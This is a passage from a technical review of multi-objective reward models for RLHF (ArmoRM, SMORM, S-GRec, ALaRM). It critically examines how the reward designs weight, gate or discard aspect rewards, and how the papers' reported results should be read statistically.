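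A small network, the gate, then takes the prompt's features and produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Wang and colleagues freeze everything else and train the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten sets of overall preferences. A conflicting aspect can therefore get almost no weight on a maths question and a large weight on a dangerous request. Because the gate's last step is a softmax, every aspect gets some positive weight, so the gate can't remove an aspect completely or reverse it the way the regression reversed readability.

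Ruling out negative weights causes a problem with length. Most of the aspect scores rise with verbosity, so any positively weighted mixture would favour long answers. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each aspect before the gate weighs them:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ makes the rank correlation between $r_i'$ and verbosity zero on UltraFeedback. Take $\lambda = 0.5$, a long answer with helpfulness 0.8 and verbosity 0.9, and a short one with helpfulness 0.7 and verbosity 0.4. The corrected scores are 0.35 and 0.50, so the short answer now wins. The long answer would have needed a lead of more than 0.25 in helpfulness.

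The correction treats the whole correlation between quality and length as bias. Some of it surely isn't, because an answer that covers everything the user asked for is often longer. The correction also makes the correlation zero only for UltraFeedback's answers. Training a policy on the corrected reward will change its answers, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the correlation will stay at zero for the new ones.

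On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one is known to be better, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and the conventional reward model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6. The gain was largest on difficult chat questions (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3), while accuracy on easy chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The two models differ in their aspect heads, gate, length correction and amount of training data, so the comparison can't show that the prompt-dependent weights caused the gain. The form of the aspect head also matters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports an average benchmark score of 62.3 for ArmoRM and 66.2 for a head that models a distribution of possible ratings, using the same data and backbone for both.

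In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) looked for conflicts inside ArmoRM. He computed the directions in the model's internal features along which helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity each increase. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, and his software classified none of the pairs as conflicting. Even so, the qualities may often disagree about which answer is better. If differences between answers were spread evenly over all directions, two qualities with a cosine of 0.34 would rank 39% of answer pairs in opposite orders, by the same geometry that links correlations to inconsistency rates. Nadaf also tested ArmoRM for biases and found almost none towards length, but it rewarded confident wording and heavy formatting. He used only two or three pairs per test, so these results only hint that correcting one bias leaves others in place.

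### An overall head beside the aspect heads

In ArmoRM the overall score is always a mixture of the aspect scores, so it misses anything people care about that no aspect measures. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the overall score its own output layer. (This is a different group from the one that selects training pairs by how well the aspects agree.) Their model, SMORM, passes each answer through one language model and feeds the result to two linear layers. One layer gives an overall score and learns from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other gives aspect scores and learns from ratings with a squared-error loss. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, and the pairs and ratings can come from different datasets.

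*Pragma-VL* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, describes both this parallel arrangement and a sequential one, where heads for helpfulness and harmlessness feed their scores into a final head. The answer then affects the overall score only through those two scores, whereas the parallel arrangement can produce an overall score that disagrees with every aspect score.

The argument for SMORM is that training on overall preferences and aspect ratings together offsets the weaknesses of each. Overall preferences are plentiful but let the model learn shortcuts, such as favouring long answers. Aspect ratings force the shared features to distinguish correctness from length, but good ratings are scarce, and a model trained on them alone is weak. Training both heads on the same features should make the overall score harder to exploit and the aspect scores more accurate.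 In the simplest setup, a developer can then train the policy on the overall score alone, because the aspect ratings have already influenced the features.

A theorem supports this last step. If both heads reach their optimum, the average of the $K$ aspect scores satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_{\text{overall}}(x,y) - \varepsilon .$$

So a high overall score guarantees that the average aspect score isn't too low. The proof assumes that the covariances between the aspects and the overall score add up to at least zero. Covariances of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3 satisfy this, although the third aspect tends to fall as the overall score rises. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a low score on the third aspect, because the other two can raise the average. The guarantee may also be loose. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, an overall score of 2 guarantees only that the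 average is at least 0.

The experimental results are more convincing than the theorem. With Mistral-7B as the base model, 40,000 preference pairs and HelpSteer2's human ratings, joint training raised the overall head's RewardBench accuracy from 68.5 to 77.8 and the aspect heads' accuracy from 66.0 to 79.9. The jointly trained aspect heads had an advantage, since the version trained alone never saw the preference pairs. In a fairer test, Zhang and colleagues made the pairs from the aspect ratings, so that joint training used no new labels. The aspect heads still gained 5.5 points on HelpSteer2 and 6.3 on UltraFeedback.

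They then trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty, which makes it easy for a policy to exploit the reward. With a conventional reward model, answers became more complex and verbose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With SMORM's overall head as the reward, all five scores rose. SMORM's aspect heads produced these scores, so the scores could share its errors, but a separate 7B reward model also rated the answers higher. GPT-4o preferred the SMORM policy's answers in 75.7% of comparisons and the conventional policy's in 23.8%.

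Joint training reduced the influence of complexity on the average score. On pairs of answers written in the same style, where only one is correct, complexity and verbosity should hardly differ. Yet in the aspect model trained alone, the complexity gap varied more from pair to pair than the helpfulness gap did (a variance of 1.29 against 0.83). When the model averaged the scores, that noise could easily outweigh the difference in correctness. After joint training, the variance was 0.11 for complexity and 0.62 for helpfulness. The average still gives complexity the same weight, but the complexity gap varies so little that it rarely changes which answer scores higher. The complexity head also became less responsive to real differences in complexity. On pairs where the better answer was the more detailed one, the mean complexity gap fell from 0.90 to 0.26.

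The designer still has to choose how strongly the two tasks influence each other by weighting their losses. When Zhang's team weighted the aspect loss ten times as heavily as the overall loss, the overall head did slightly worse than one trained alone. With a weight of 0.01, the aspect heads did slightly worse than aspect heads trained alone. The overall head and the aspect heads both benefited from joint training at weights between these two.

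### S-GRec: using the overall score only when it agrees

Even a well-trained overall score may conflict with another reward that the developer considers more important. *S-GRec* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in advertising at Tencent, where the main reward for a policy that generates recommendations is commercial. A language model also rates each item on four aspects: fit with the user's long-term interests, fit with their developing interests, novelty, and fit with the time and place.

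A second training stage trains the judge model to combine the four ratings into one score, with weights that depend on the user. For each user, the model generates several sets of whole-number weights, each 0 or higher. A set gets a reward of 1 if its weighted totals rank two items in the same order as human-checked labels. GRPO then makes the rewarded sets more likely. Because a weight can be 0, the model can drop an aspect for one user and keep it for another.

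The combined score, which the paper calls semantic, then has to pass a gate. For each rollout, Jiang and colleagues compute one advantage from the business reward and one from the semantic score, and train on

$$A = A_{\text{biz}} + \lambda A_{\text{sem}}, \qquad \lambda = \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign} A_{\text{biz}} = \operatorname{sign} A_{\text{sem}}\big]\cdot \frac{\min(|A_{\text{biz}}|, |A_{\text{sem}}|)}{\max(|A_{\text{biz}}|, |A_{\text{sem}}|) + \epsilon},$$

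where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the business advantage is 1 and the semantic one is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the total is 1.25. If they are 0.5 and 2, $\lambda$ is 0.25 and the total is 1. If they are 1 and −0.5, $\lambda$ is 0 and the total stays at 1. The semantic score can at most double a business advantage, and it can never reduce or reverse one. The gate never checks whether the four aspects agree with one another, so a conflict among them is still settled by the weights.

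The two advantages had the same sign on 45.4% of rollouts on public Amazon data and 49.8% in Tencent's system, so the gate discards the semantic signal more than half the time. Jiang and colleagues conclude that conflicts are frequent, but one would expect agreement this close to 50% if the rewards were unrelated rather than opposed.

They tested the parts of the rule on two Amazon datasets, Office Products and Industrial and Scientific. Here the business reward depends on whether the policy recommends the item the user chose next. The hit rate is the share of users for whom that item is among the top ten recommendations, and NDCG also increases when the item is ranked higher.

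| Training signal | Office: hit rate | Office: NDCG | Industrial: hit rate | Industrial: NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business reward only | 16.34% | 0.1242 | 15.86% | 0.1167 |
| Sum of raw rewards | 9.04% | 0.0761 | 5.85% | 0.0543 |
| Sum of advantages | 15.15% | 0.1223 | 13.48% | 0.1020 |
| Size limit without sign gate | 16.91% | 0.1302 | 15.91% | 0.1169 |
| Sign gate without size limit | 16.52% | 0.1294 | 16.24% | 0.1189 |
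| Full rule | 16.89% | 0.1308 | 16.32% | 0.1202 |

Adding the raw rewards greatly reduced performance, but standardising them recovered most of the loss without discarding anything, so the main cause was probably the difference in scale rather than the conflict. Standardised advantages without a gate still performed worse than using no semantic score. The sign gate made almost no difference on Office once the size limit was in place, but nearly all the improvement on Industrial depended on it.

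Without the sign gate, the size limit lets an opposing semantic advantage weaken or cancel the business advantage, but not reverse it. The comparison is therefore between ignoring an opposing semantic advantage and letting it shrink the update, and the better choice differs between the two datasets. Jiang and colleagues report one figure per variant and no spread across seeds, so small differences are hard to trust. The figures also measure only the final recommendations, so they don't show whether the gate made training steadier.

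The same experiments compare fixed weights with weights learned for each user. With the full gate in place, equal weights on the aspects gave an NDCG of 0.1257 on Office and 0.1170 on Industrial, while learned weights gave 0.1308 and 0.1202. The hit rates differed less. Learned weights therefore helped mainly with the order of the recommendations, and they required 40,000 labelled pairs.

### A small weight and no weight

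In the wasp example, cutting the weight on safety to 0.05 would have much the same effect as removing it, since A would win either way. The two differ when the other aspects tie. Suppose the policy samples two versions of answer A that are equally helpful and concise, but only one mentions protective clothing, so their safety scores are 0.7 and 0.4. With a weight of 0.05, their totals differ by 0.015. If these two are the whole group, GRPO's rescaling still gives them advantages of +1 and −1, as large as if safety had all the weight. With safety removed, both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. PPO doesn't rescale rewards within a group, so the small weight would normally have only a small effect.

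The weight alone is also a poor measure of how much an aspect matters on a given pair of answers. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the weight by the difference between the two answers' scores on that aspect. An aspect with a weight of 0.05 and a score gap of 4 contributes 0.2 to the total, more than the 0.15 from an aspect with a weight of 0.3 and a gap of 0.5.

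They trained reward models with 20 scoring heads whose roles were learned in training, then tested the effect of removing each head on the pairs of answers where it contributed most. This changed the preferred answer in only about 7% of those pairs in Reddit data and about 1% in a larger preference dataset. The heads probably overlap, so the remaining ones usually favor the same answer. But these percentages count only reversals, and a policy trained with PPO also responds to changes in the size of the score gap between the two answers.

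Go and colleagues tested removal more directly by keeping only some of their 14 features. They ranked helpfulness first, then the others from the largest positive weight to the most negative. The top six features gave a win rate of 75.4% and all 14 gave 74.2%, with standard errors of more than three points. Discarding eight features, including all those with negative weights, therefore did not detectably change the win rate. Readability was one of the eight, but the judge compared the answers only as a whole, so the test could have missed a change in readability.

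## ALaRM in question answering: keeping one aspect and discarding three

S-GRec decides for each rollout whether a second reward counts, while ALaRM makes most of that decision before training. Lai and colleagues compare several candidate aspects with the holistic reward and keep only the one that agrees with it most often. During training, this aspect counts only for answers with a high holistic reward.

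Like Wu and colleagues, Lai and colleagues think that holistic rewards are unreliable on long answers and that aspect rewards can supply more detail. But they argue that if a developer simply adds up the aspect rewards, nobody can trace a change in the total to one aspect, and some of the aspects will conflict. They discard the conflicting ones to "stabilize the supervision signals".

### Picking factuality

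The starting policy is the fine-tuned T5-large model from Wu and colleagues. For each of the 3,853 training questions in QA-Feedback, it generates one answer by greedy decoding and one by sampling. UltraRM-13B, a general-purpose reward model, gives each answer a holistic score. Lai and colleagues used UltraRM without further training on preferences from QA-Feedback.

Lai and colleagues then score the same answers on four candidate aspects. They use the models from Wu's team for relevance, factuality and completeness, and count tokens for length. The relevance and factuality models score each sub-sentence or sentence separately, so Lai and colleagues convert their output into the share predicted to be free of errors. This share, which they call the factuality rate when it measures factuality, had a much lower inconsistency rate for factuality than the other three candidates had, so they kept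 factuality. The training command published with their code discards relevance and completeness by setting their weights to 0.

The procedure keeps the aspect with the lowest rate, but has no rule for how low that rate should be or when a second aspect could stay. Lai and colleagues say automatic selection still needs work.

Ties may have helped factuality get selected, because tied pairs never count as disagreements and short answers often have the same factuality rate. Suppose every answer has four sentences, each with an independent 75% chance of being correct. Two answers would then have the same factuality rate in 32% of pairs. A factuality rate unrelated to the holistic reward would disagree with it on only 34% of pairs, compared with 50% for an unrelated aspect without ties. Token counts and completeness scores rarely tie, so ties do little to lower their disagreement rates. Lai and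 colleagues don't report how many pairs tied.

ALaRM also reports a second check, which excludes ties. It compares how often each reward scores the greedy answer above the sampled one, and the rate for factuality was the closest to the holistic reward's. This is fairly weak evidence because it compares averages. Two rewards that each score the greedy answer higher on 70% of pairs could rank every pair the same way or differ on as many as 60% of them.

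### A bonus above the threshold

Lai and colleagues first normalise the holistic score. They subtract the mean score of the starting policy's sampled answers and divide by the standard deviation, so a normalised score $h$ of 0 belongs to an average answer from the starting policy. They set the threshold at 0.6, which about 30% of those answers exceed. Below it, an answer gets only its holistic reward. Above it, the answer also gets a factuality bonus. For an answer with $n$ sentences, the rule is

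$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} 5h & \text{if } h < 0.6,\\[4pt] 5h + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma(f_j) & \text{if } h \ge 0.6, \end{cases}$$

where $f_j$ is 0.5 if the factuality model accepts sentence $j$ and −0.5 if it rejects it. Lai and colleagues chose the weight of 5 by trial and error. They describe the rule in words, and this formula assumes that the weight applies on both sides of the threshold and that the sigmoid applies to each sentence separately, which seems the natural reading because the factuality model scores sentence by sentence.

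The sigmoid turns 0.5 into 0.622 and −0.5 into 0.378. Both values are positive, so the bonus cannot reduce the reward. An answer below the threshold gets less than $5 \times 0.6 = 3$ and an answer above it gets more than 3, so every answer above the threshold gets a higher reward than every answer below it, whatever the factuality model predicts.

Here are two invented answers on either side of the threshold, scored in four ways:

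| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised holistic score | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sentences accepted / rejected | 4 / 0 | 1 / 3 |
| Holistic reward only | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| Holistic plus raw factuality scores | 4.50 | 2.25 |
| Threshold without the sigmoid | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| ALaRM | 2.50 | 5.01 |

A plain sum scores A far above B because B has three false sentences. With a threshold but no sigmoid, B gets a penalty of 1 for its false sentences and falls below A, so the policy would earn more reward by staying just under the threshold. The sigmoid removes this incentive because B's four sentences now add 1.76 to its reward.

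If the factuality model is right, A may well be the better answer in this example, yet ALaRM widens B's lead from 0.75 to 2.51 because its rule settles the conflict entirely in favour of the holistic reward. Factuality can change the order only when both answers are above the threshold. For example, an answer with a holistic score of 0.8 and three accepted sentences earns 5.87, less than the 6.37 earned by an answer with a holistic score of 0.7, four accepted sentences and one rejected sentence.

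The reward also jumps at the threshold. For an answer with three accepted sentences and one rejected, the bonus is 2.24, the same gain as raising its holistic score by 0.45. A small error in UltraRM's score could therefore change the reward a lot for answers that score near 0.6. This seems odd in a method meant to steady a noisy reward, though Lai and colleagues intended the jump as an incentive to cross the threshold.

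ALaRM describes training as two successive sub-tasks for the policy, first reaching a high holistic score and then improving on both rewards. In practice, the rule applies to each sampled answer, so the same batch contains answers at both stages from the start. Only answers that UltraRM rates highly get feedback on individual sentences, and at the start of training about 70% of answers get just a single holistic score.

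### Setup and average scores

Lai and colleagues trained with PPO and LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each run went through the training questions twice, with four sampled answers per question, for a total of about 30,000 episodes. They compared ALaRM with policies trained on three other rewards: UltraRM alone, the raw factuality scores alone, and the weighted sum of the two without a threshold or a sigmoid. They trained each policy with three seeds and tested it on the 948 test questions with greedy decoding.

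| Training reward | Mean length (tokens) | Factuality rate | Mean holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALaRM | 97.6 | 0.752 | 0.617 |
| Holistic only | 87.8 | 0.736 | 0.608 |
| Weighted sum | 98.5 | 0.738 | 0.598 |
| Factuality only | 116.8 | 0.752 | 0.538 |

ALaRM has the highest holistic score and shares the highest factuality rate, so it appears to avoid the compromise that the weighted sum makes, but the differences are small. Lai and colleagues call its holistic score significantly higher than the others, but it is only 0.009 above that of the holistic-only policy, which is less than a hundredth of a standard deviation if these means are on the normalised scale. Its factuality rate is 1.6 percentage points above that policy's, or roughly one more correct sentence in every 60.

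All four policies may have been little more factual than the model they started from. On the same test questions, Wu and colleagues reported a factuality score of 0.749 for the starting policy and 0.816 after training on relevance, factuality and completeness together. The two teams' scores are not strictly comparable, because Wu and colleagues pooled all sentences while Lai and colleagues averaged over answers, and the teams also trained differently. Still, the policy trained on all three aspects scored clearly higher on factuality than any policy in the ALaRM experiment, including the one trained on factuality alone.

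The comparison with the weighted sum is also hard to interpret because the two methods give factuality different weights. Turning a false sentence into a true one adds 1 to the weighted sum. In ALaRM, the sigmoid reduces that gain to 0.245, and below the threshold there is no gain. ALaRM's higher holistic score may therefore come mostly from the smaller weight on factuality rather than from the threshold. A weighted sum with the factuality weight cut to about a quarter would have been a useful baseline. It is also unclear whether Lai and colleagues tuned the holistic weight of 5 separately for the two methods.

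More importantly for the question of discarding, no run in the experiment keeps all the aspects. The weighted sum combines the holistic reward with factuality and omits the same three aspects as ALaRM (relevance, completeness and length). So the main comparison tests ways of adding factuality to a holistic reward, and can't show whether dropping the other three aspects helped. The published training command has separate weights for relevance and completeness, so a run with both would presumably have been easy to add. Lai and colleagues also don't report how relevant or complete the trained policies' answers were, so the table wouldn't show if a policy became worse on an aspect they discarded.

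The case for the method also assumes that a more accurate reward trains a better policy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that this doesn't always hold on the same dataset, in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained reward models for the same three aspects and saved them at different stages, which gave factuality models with accuracies from 64% to 77%. They then trained T5 models of three sizes with PPO and scored the results with the three reward models from Wu's team. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models. Chance may explain part of this, because they picked the best results from many combinations of reward model and training length. Most of the reward models were moderately accurate, so a lucky run would probably have used one of those.

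### Head-to-head results

Lai and colleagues also compared the policies' answers question by question, using the holistic reward, the factuality rate and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. They had gpt-3.5-turbo compare each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted only the pairs where it picked the same answer both times. The win rate is the share of wins after dropping ties. ALaRM's win rates are below, in percent, with the spread across the three seeds.

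| ALaRM against | Holistic reward | Factuality rate | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic only | 50.9 ± 0.5 | 55.6 ± 2.6 | 59.1 ± 1.9 |
| Factuality only | 57.3 ± 3.9 | 51.3 ± 3.2 | 49.2 ± 4.0 |
| Weighted sum | 51.5 ± 1.1 | 55.4 ± 4.4 | 54.0 ± 5.9 |

ALaRM wins eight of the nine comparisons. It loses the other to the factuality-only policy, which gpt-3.5-turbo preferred by 50.8% to 49.2%. Lai and colleagues write on their project page that ALaRM is best in pairwise comparisons. That is true of its average win rate over the three opponents, which under gpt-3.5-turbo is 54.1%, compared with 53.4% for the factuality-only policy. But a developer who trusted this judge would have no clear reason to add a 13-billion-parameter holistic reward model to the factuality reward.

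Only one of the nine results is clearly more than chance. If the spreads are standard deviations, which the paper doesn't specify, three seeds give a 95% interval of 54.4% to 63.7% for ALaRM's win rate against the holistic-only policy under gpt-3.5-turbo. The other eight intervals all include 50%. Most of the results favour ALaRM, which is some evidence for it, but they all depend on the same three ALaRM runs, so a lucky set of seeds would improve every result.

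The judges also disagree about the two simplest policies. The holistic reward, UltraRM, rates the holistic-only policy above the factuality-only policy in 55.9% of comparisons, while gpt-3.5-turbo rates the factuality-only policy higher, also in 55.9%. UltraRM's result is expected, since the holistic-only policy was trained on its scores. But if gpt-3.5-turbo is right, UltraRM is a poor guide to quality on this task, and agreement with it was a bad reason for choosing an aspect, even if the choice turned out well. If gpt-3.5-turbo is wrong, ALaRM's only clear win is weak evidence for the method.

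There is some reason to doubt UltraRM's accuracy here. Lai and colleagues don't report it on QA-Feedback, and newer reward models have done badly at judging long answers. On *LFQA-E* (2024), a benchmark for judging long answers to questions, two reward models from the Skywork series scored 52.2% and 54.0%, compared with 75.3% and 71.8% on RewardBench. These results come from other questions and other reward models, so UltraRM may do better on QA-Feedback, but a good score on general benchmarks doesn't guarantee that it will.

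### Variation between seeds

The aim was to stabilise training, so the spread across seeds matters as much as the averages. The table gives this spread, in percentage points, for each policy's average win rate against the other three.

| Training reward | Holistic reward | Factuality rate | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic only | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Factuality only | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
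| Weighted sum | 0.7 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| ALaRM | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

ALaRM varied less than the factuality-only policy under all three judges, and less than the weighted sum under two of them but more under the third. The holistic reward alone varied slightly less than ALaRM under every judge, so these figures give no sign that adding the factuality reward made training steadier. At most, they suggest that ALaRM added factuality with less extra variation than the weighted sum did.

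The difference in spread between ALaRM and the weighted sum may be due to chance. With three seeds per method, one spread would have to be about six times the other for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and the largest gap between these two methods is less than threefold. A policy's average win rate also changes when its opponents vary, so part of ALaRM's spread comes from variation in the other policies. Running more seeds would have been feasible, since a run took about two hours on eight GPUs and ten seeds for each of the four methods would have taken about 80 hours on the same machine.

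Lai and colleagues publish no reward curves, so readers can't tell whether training was smoother within a run. They also don't vary the threshold or the weight of 5, which would have shown how sensitive the policy is to small changes in the reward.

### Does the bonus lengthen answers?

The bonus in ALaRM is a sum of positive terms, one per sentence, so an extra sentence always increases it, even if the sentence is false. Five false sentences get a bonus of 1.89, slightly more than the 1.87 for three true ones. If 75% of sentences are correct, an additional sentence adds 0.56 on average. Above the threshold, adding that sentence raises the total reward unless it lowers the normalised holistic score by more than 0.11.

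Wu and colleagues found that more than 80% of the factual errors people marked in this dataset were in direct answers to the question, with few in the surrounding background information. This makes the incentive stronger, because adding background is a fairly safe way to earn the bonus. The relevance reward would have penalised some of it, but the selection step had removed that reward.

The reported lengths are consistent with such an effect. ALaRM's answers are 11% longer than the holistic-only policy's, and the factuality-only policy's are 33% longer. Lai and colleagues didn't test whether the bonus caused the extra length, so that link is an inference. The sigmoid can't be the whole explanation, because the weighted sum has no sigmoid and its answers are about as long as ALaRM's.

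The arithmetic may explain why ALaRM and the weighted sum are so close. Without the sigmoid, a true sentence adds 0.5 to the reward and a false one subtracts 0.5, so at 75% accuracy an extra sentence still adds 0.25 on average. ALaRM adds 0.56 per extra sentence, but only above the threshold. If between 30% and 50% of answers are above it, the average over all answers is between 0.17 and 0.28 per extra sentence, close to the weighted sum's average.

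Another possible explanation is that the policy learned to copy from the passages, which could make its answers longer. Wu's team noticed that the factuality model often made mistakes on sentences that heavily rephrased the passages, so training on that model might encourage copying. Averaging the reward over sentences instead of summing it would help separate the two explanations. The average is still always positive, so answers above the threshold would still receive a higher reward than those below it, but adding a sentence would no longer automatically increase the reward.

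Length could also have affected the judge, gpt-3.5-turbo. The holistic-only policy wrote the shortest answers and lost to all three others. The judge's prompt included a worked example in which a comprehensive description beats a joke, which may have biased it toward fuller answers. Some of ALaRM's 59.1% win rate over the holistic-only policy may be due to the extra ten tokens in its answers. Length can't explain its 54.0% win rate against the weighted sum, because those two policies wrote answers of nearly equal length, but that result is well within chance.

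### Old models and an old judge

The models and the judge in this experiment are old. T5-large has fewer than a billion parameters and dates from 2020, and the version of gpt-3.5-turbo that Lai and colleagues used is from November 2023. *RLAR* (2026), a paper on reward systems for training on several tasks, uses policies with 8 billion parameters and includes GPT-5 among the models that score their answers. Work on conflicting rewards, including *GD$^2$PO*, still cites ALaRM, but ALaRM's numbers may not carry over to current models.

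With a stronger policy, the factuality bonus would become little more than a reward for length. If 98% of sentences were correct, most pairs of four-sentence answers would contain no errors, so the factuality model could rarely distinguish between them. An extra sentence would still add about 0.62 to the reward.

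## ALaRM in machine translation, and the test of its selection step

Lai and colleagues also tried ALaRM on translation, using software tools in place of trained aspect models. They expected overall preferences to be noisy because readers want different things, such as a literary or technical style. For both tasks, they tested the selection step by running ALaRM with each candidate aspect in turn.

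### Why they chose grammar

The data come from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in Spanish and English, with 63,000 training examples and 30,000 test examples. The policy is mT5-base, a small multilingual model. After ordinary fine-tuning, it had a BLEU score of 31.57, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. PPO training then ran for about 13,000 episodes, so it used at most about a fifth of the training sentences. UltraRM-13B again supplied the holistic reward.

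There were three candidate aspects:

- Grammar, from LanguageTool, which flags individual words.
- Language confidence, from Lingua, which estimates how likely a text is to be in a given language.
- Readability, from Textstat, which estimates how hard a text is to read.

Grammar had the lowest inconsistency rate with UltraRM, so they kept it and gave the other two a weight of 0.

Ties may have favoured grammar more than they favoured factuality in question answering. In the trained policies' translations, LanguageTool flags about 1.2% of tokens, or 0.44 errors in an average-length translation. If errors were randomly distributed, 64% of translations would have none, and in 41% of pairs neither translation would have any. A grammar score unrelated to UltraRM would then disagree with it on only about 29% of pairs, compared with 34% in the factuality example. The pairs used for selection came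 from the policy before PPO, and one translation in each was sampled, so they probably had more errors and fewer ties.

### A bonus for every token

The threshold rule is the same as in question answering, with a holistic weight of 3 and a threshold of 0.5. About 30% of the translations sampled from the starting policy exceed this threshold. The grammar reward is −1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other token. The sigmoid turns these values into 0.269 and 0.5, and a translation above the threshold receives their sum over all its tokens.

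This makes the bonus very large. A 37-token translation without errors gets a bonus of 18.5, equivalent to raising its normalised holistic score by more than six standard deviations. In question answering, the corresponding jump was equivalent to about half a standard deviation. ALaRM is therefore close to a pass-or-fail test on UltraRM's score in translation.

The bonus also depends more on length than on grammar. Correcting an error adds 0.23, while an extra correct token adds 0.5. A 38-token translation with two errors gets 18.54, slightly more than a 37-token translation with none. In the weighted sum, which uses the raw grammar scores, correcting an error adds 1 and an extra correct token adds nothing.

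### Better win rates, the same error rate

The table gives the mean scores on the test set and each policy's average win rate, in percent, against the other three. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Lai and colleagues used 3,000 random test examples.

| Training reward | Mean holistic score | Grammar error rate | Mean length (tokens) | Win rate, holistic | Win rate, grammar | Win rate, gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
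| Holistic only | 0.919 | 1.203% | 36.7 | 50.0 | 49.2 | 50.4 |
| Grammar only | 0.908 | 1.190% | 36.5 | 48.1 | 47.1 | 48.6 |
| Weighted sum | 0.918 | 1.197% | 36.5 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 49.2 |
| ALaRM | 0.928 | 1.203% | 37.0 | 52.1 | 58.2 | 51.7 |

ALaRM beats all three opponents under all three judges. If the reported spreads over three seeds are standard deviations, its wins under UltraRM are statistically significant, though barely so against the holistic-only policy (51.7%, with a 95% interval of 50.1% to 53.3%). UltraRM also supplied most of the training signal, so these wins mainly show that ALaRM optimised it a little better. The six intervals under the other two judges, one of which is gpt-3.5-turbo, all contain 50%.

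The grammar results, which look the most impressive, are misleading. ALaRM has the same mean error rate as the holistic-only policy, even though it has the lower error rate in 57.8% of their untied comparisons. Both can be true because a win rate excludes ties and doesn't reflect the size of each win. For example, if 60 of 100 pairs tie and ALaRM wins 23 of the others and loses 17, its win rate is 57.5%, but the means are equal if its losses are on average about a third larger than its wins.

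Differences in length probably explain the many small wins. The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of tokens. (The paper's definition inverts this fraction, but values near 1.2% only make sense as errors per token.) If two translations of a sentence each contain one flagged word, perhaps a surname that LanguageTool doesn't recognize, the rate is 2.70% for one of 37 tokens and 2.78% for one of 36. The longer translation wins without being more grammatical. The grammar win rates follow the order of length, with ALaRM's translations the longest and the holistic-only policy's next. The two policies with the lowest mean error rates have the lowest win rates. Comparing the number of errors in each pair would test this explanation, but Lai and colleagues report only the rates.

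The four policies produce about equally grammatical translations. The best and worst mean error rates differ by about one error in 200 translations, and even training on grammar alone made almost no difference. Better grammar therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement in ALaRM's holistic score. The large jump at the threshold could explain it alone, since it strongly rewards the policy for raising UltraRM's score above 0.5.

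### Each aspect on its own

To test the selection step, the researchers trained ALaRM with one aspect at a time and compared the resulting policies. For translation, they added length as a fourth candidate aspect. The table gives each policy's average win rate against the other three, with the spread over three seeds.

| Task | Aspect used in ALaRM | Holistic reward | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
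| Question answering | Factuality (chosen) | 51.93 ± 1.66 | 54.74 ± 0.70 |
| | Relevance | 46.89 ± 0.72 | 55.44 ± 1.12 |
| | Completeness | 49.51 ± 0.82 | 44.97 ± 1.52 |
| | Length | 51.67 ± 0.22 | 44.84 ± 1.32 |
| Translation | Grammar (chosen) | 51.58 ± 0.64 | 50.61 ± 1.62 |
| | Language confidence | 49.20 ± 0.46 | 48.66 ± 1.26 |
| | Readability | 49.53 ± 0.42 | 50.59 ± 1.06 |
| | Length | 49.69 ± 0.26 | 50.14 ± 1.75 |

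On their project page, Lai and colleagues say that this demonstrates the effectiveness of reward selection. The chosen aspects rank first under UltraRM in both tasks, but this is a weak test because they were chosen for agreeing with UltraRM. Even by this measure, length nearly matches factuality in question answering, although length had a much higher inconsistency rate. The inconsistency rate therefore did not reliably predict how much an aspect would raise the holistic reward in training.

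gpt-3.5-turbo had no part in the selection, and under this judge the rule does no better than a tie. Relevance, which the rule rejected, has a slightly higher win rate than factuality and beats it head to head by 51.05% to 48.95%, a difference well within chance. In translation, readability trails grammar by 0.02 points. The rule did avoid completeness and length in question answering, which were about ten points worse than factuality. So it picked one of the two good aspects and rejected the other.

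The poor result for length also makes it less likely that ALaRM did well in the main question-answering experiment just because gpt-3.5-turbo is biased toward long answers. This assumes that rewarding length made the answers longer, but Lai and colleagues don't report lengths for these runs.

The aspects also differ in how much reward they provide, and the test doesn't control for this. Factuality and relevance, the two that did well under gpt-3.5-turbo, both score parts of an answer separately, which may matter more than whether they agree with UltraRM. In translation, grammar adds about 18 points above the threshold and each of the others adds roughly 1 at most, so grammar's lead under UltraRM could come from the size of its bonus.

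### When the holistic reward is biased

Lai and colleagues noticed that the two judges disagree about some aspects. They attribute this to biases in the holistic reward, which may consistently overlook some aspects or overvalue others. They treat such bias as a separate problem from inconsistency and outside the paper's scope.

But if they are right about the bias, it affects the selection directly. If UltraRM gives too little weight to relevance, the rule will tend to discard the aspect that could correct this, as with the conciseness reward in the boiling-point example. Relevance had the lowest win rate of the four under UltraRM and the highest under gpt-3.5-turbo, which fits this account. A bias in gpt-3.5-turbo would also fit these results, and only human ratings of the answers could distinguish the two explanations.

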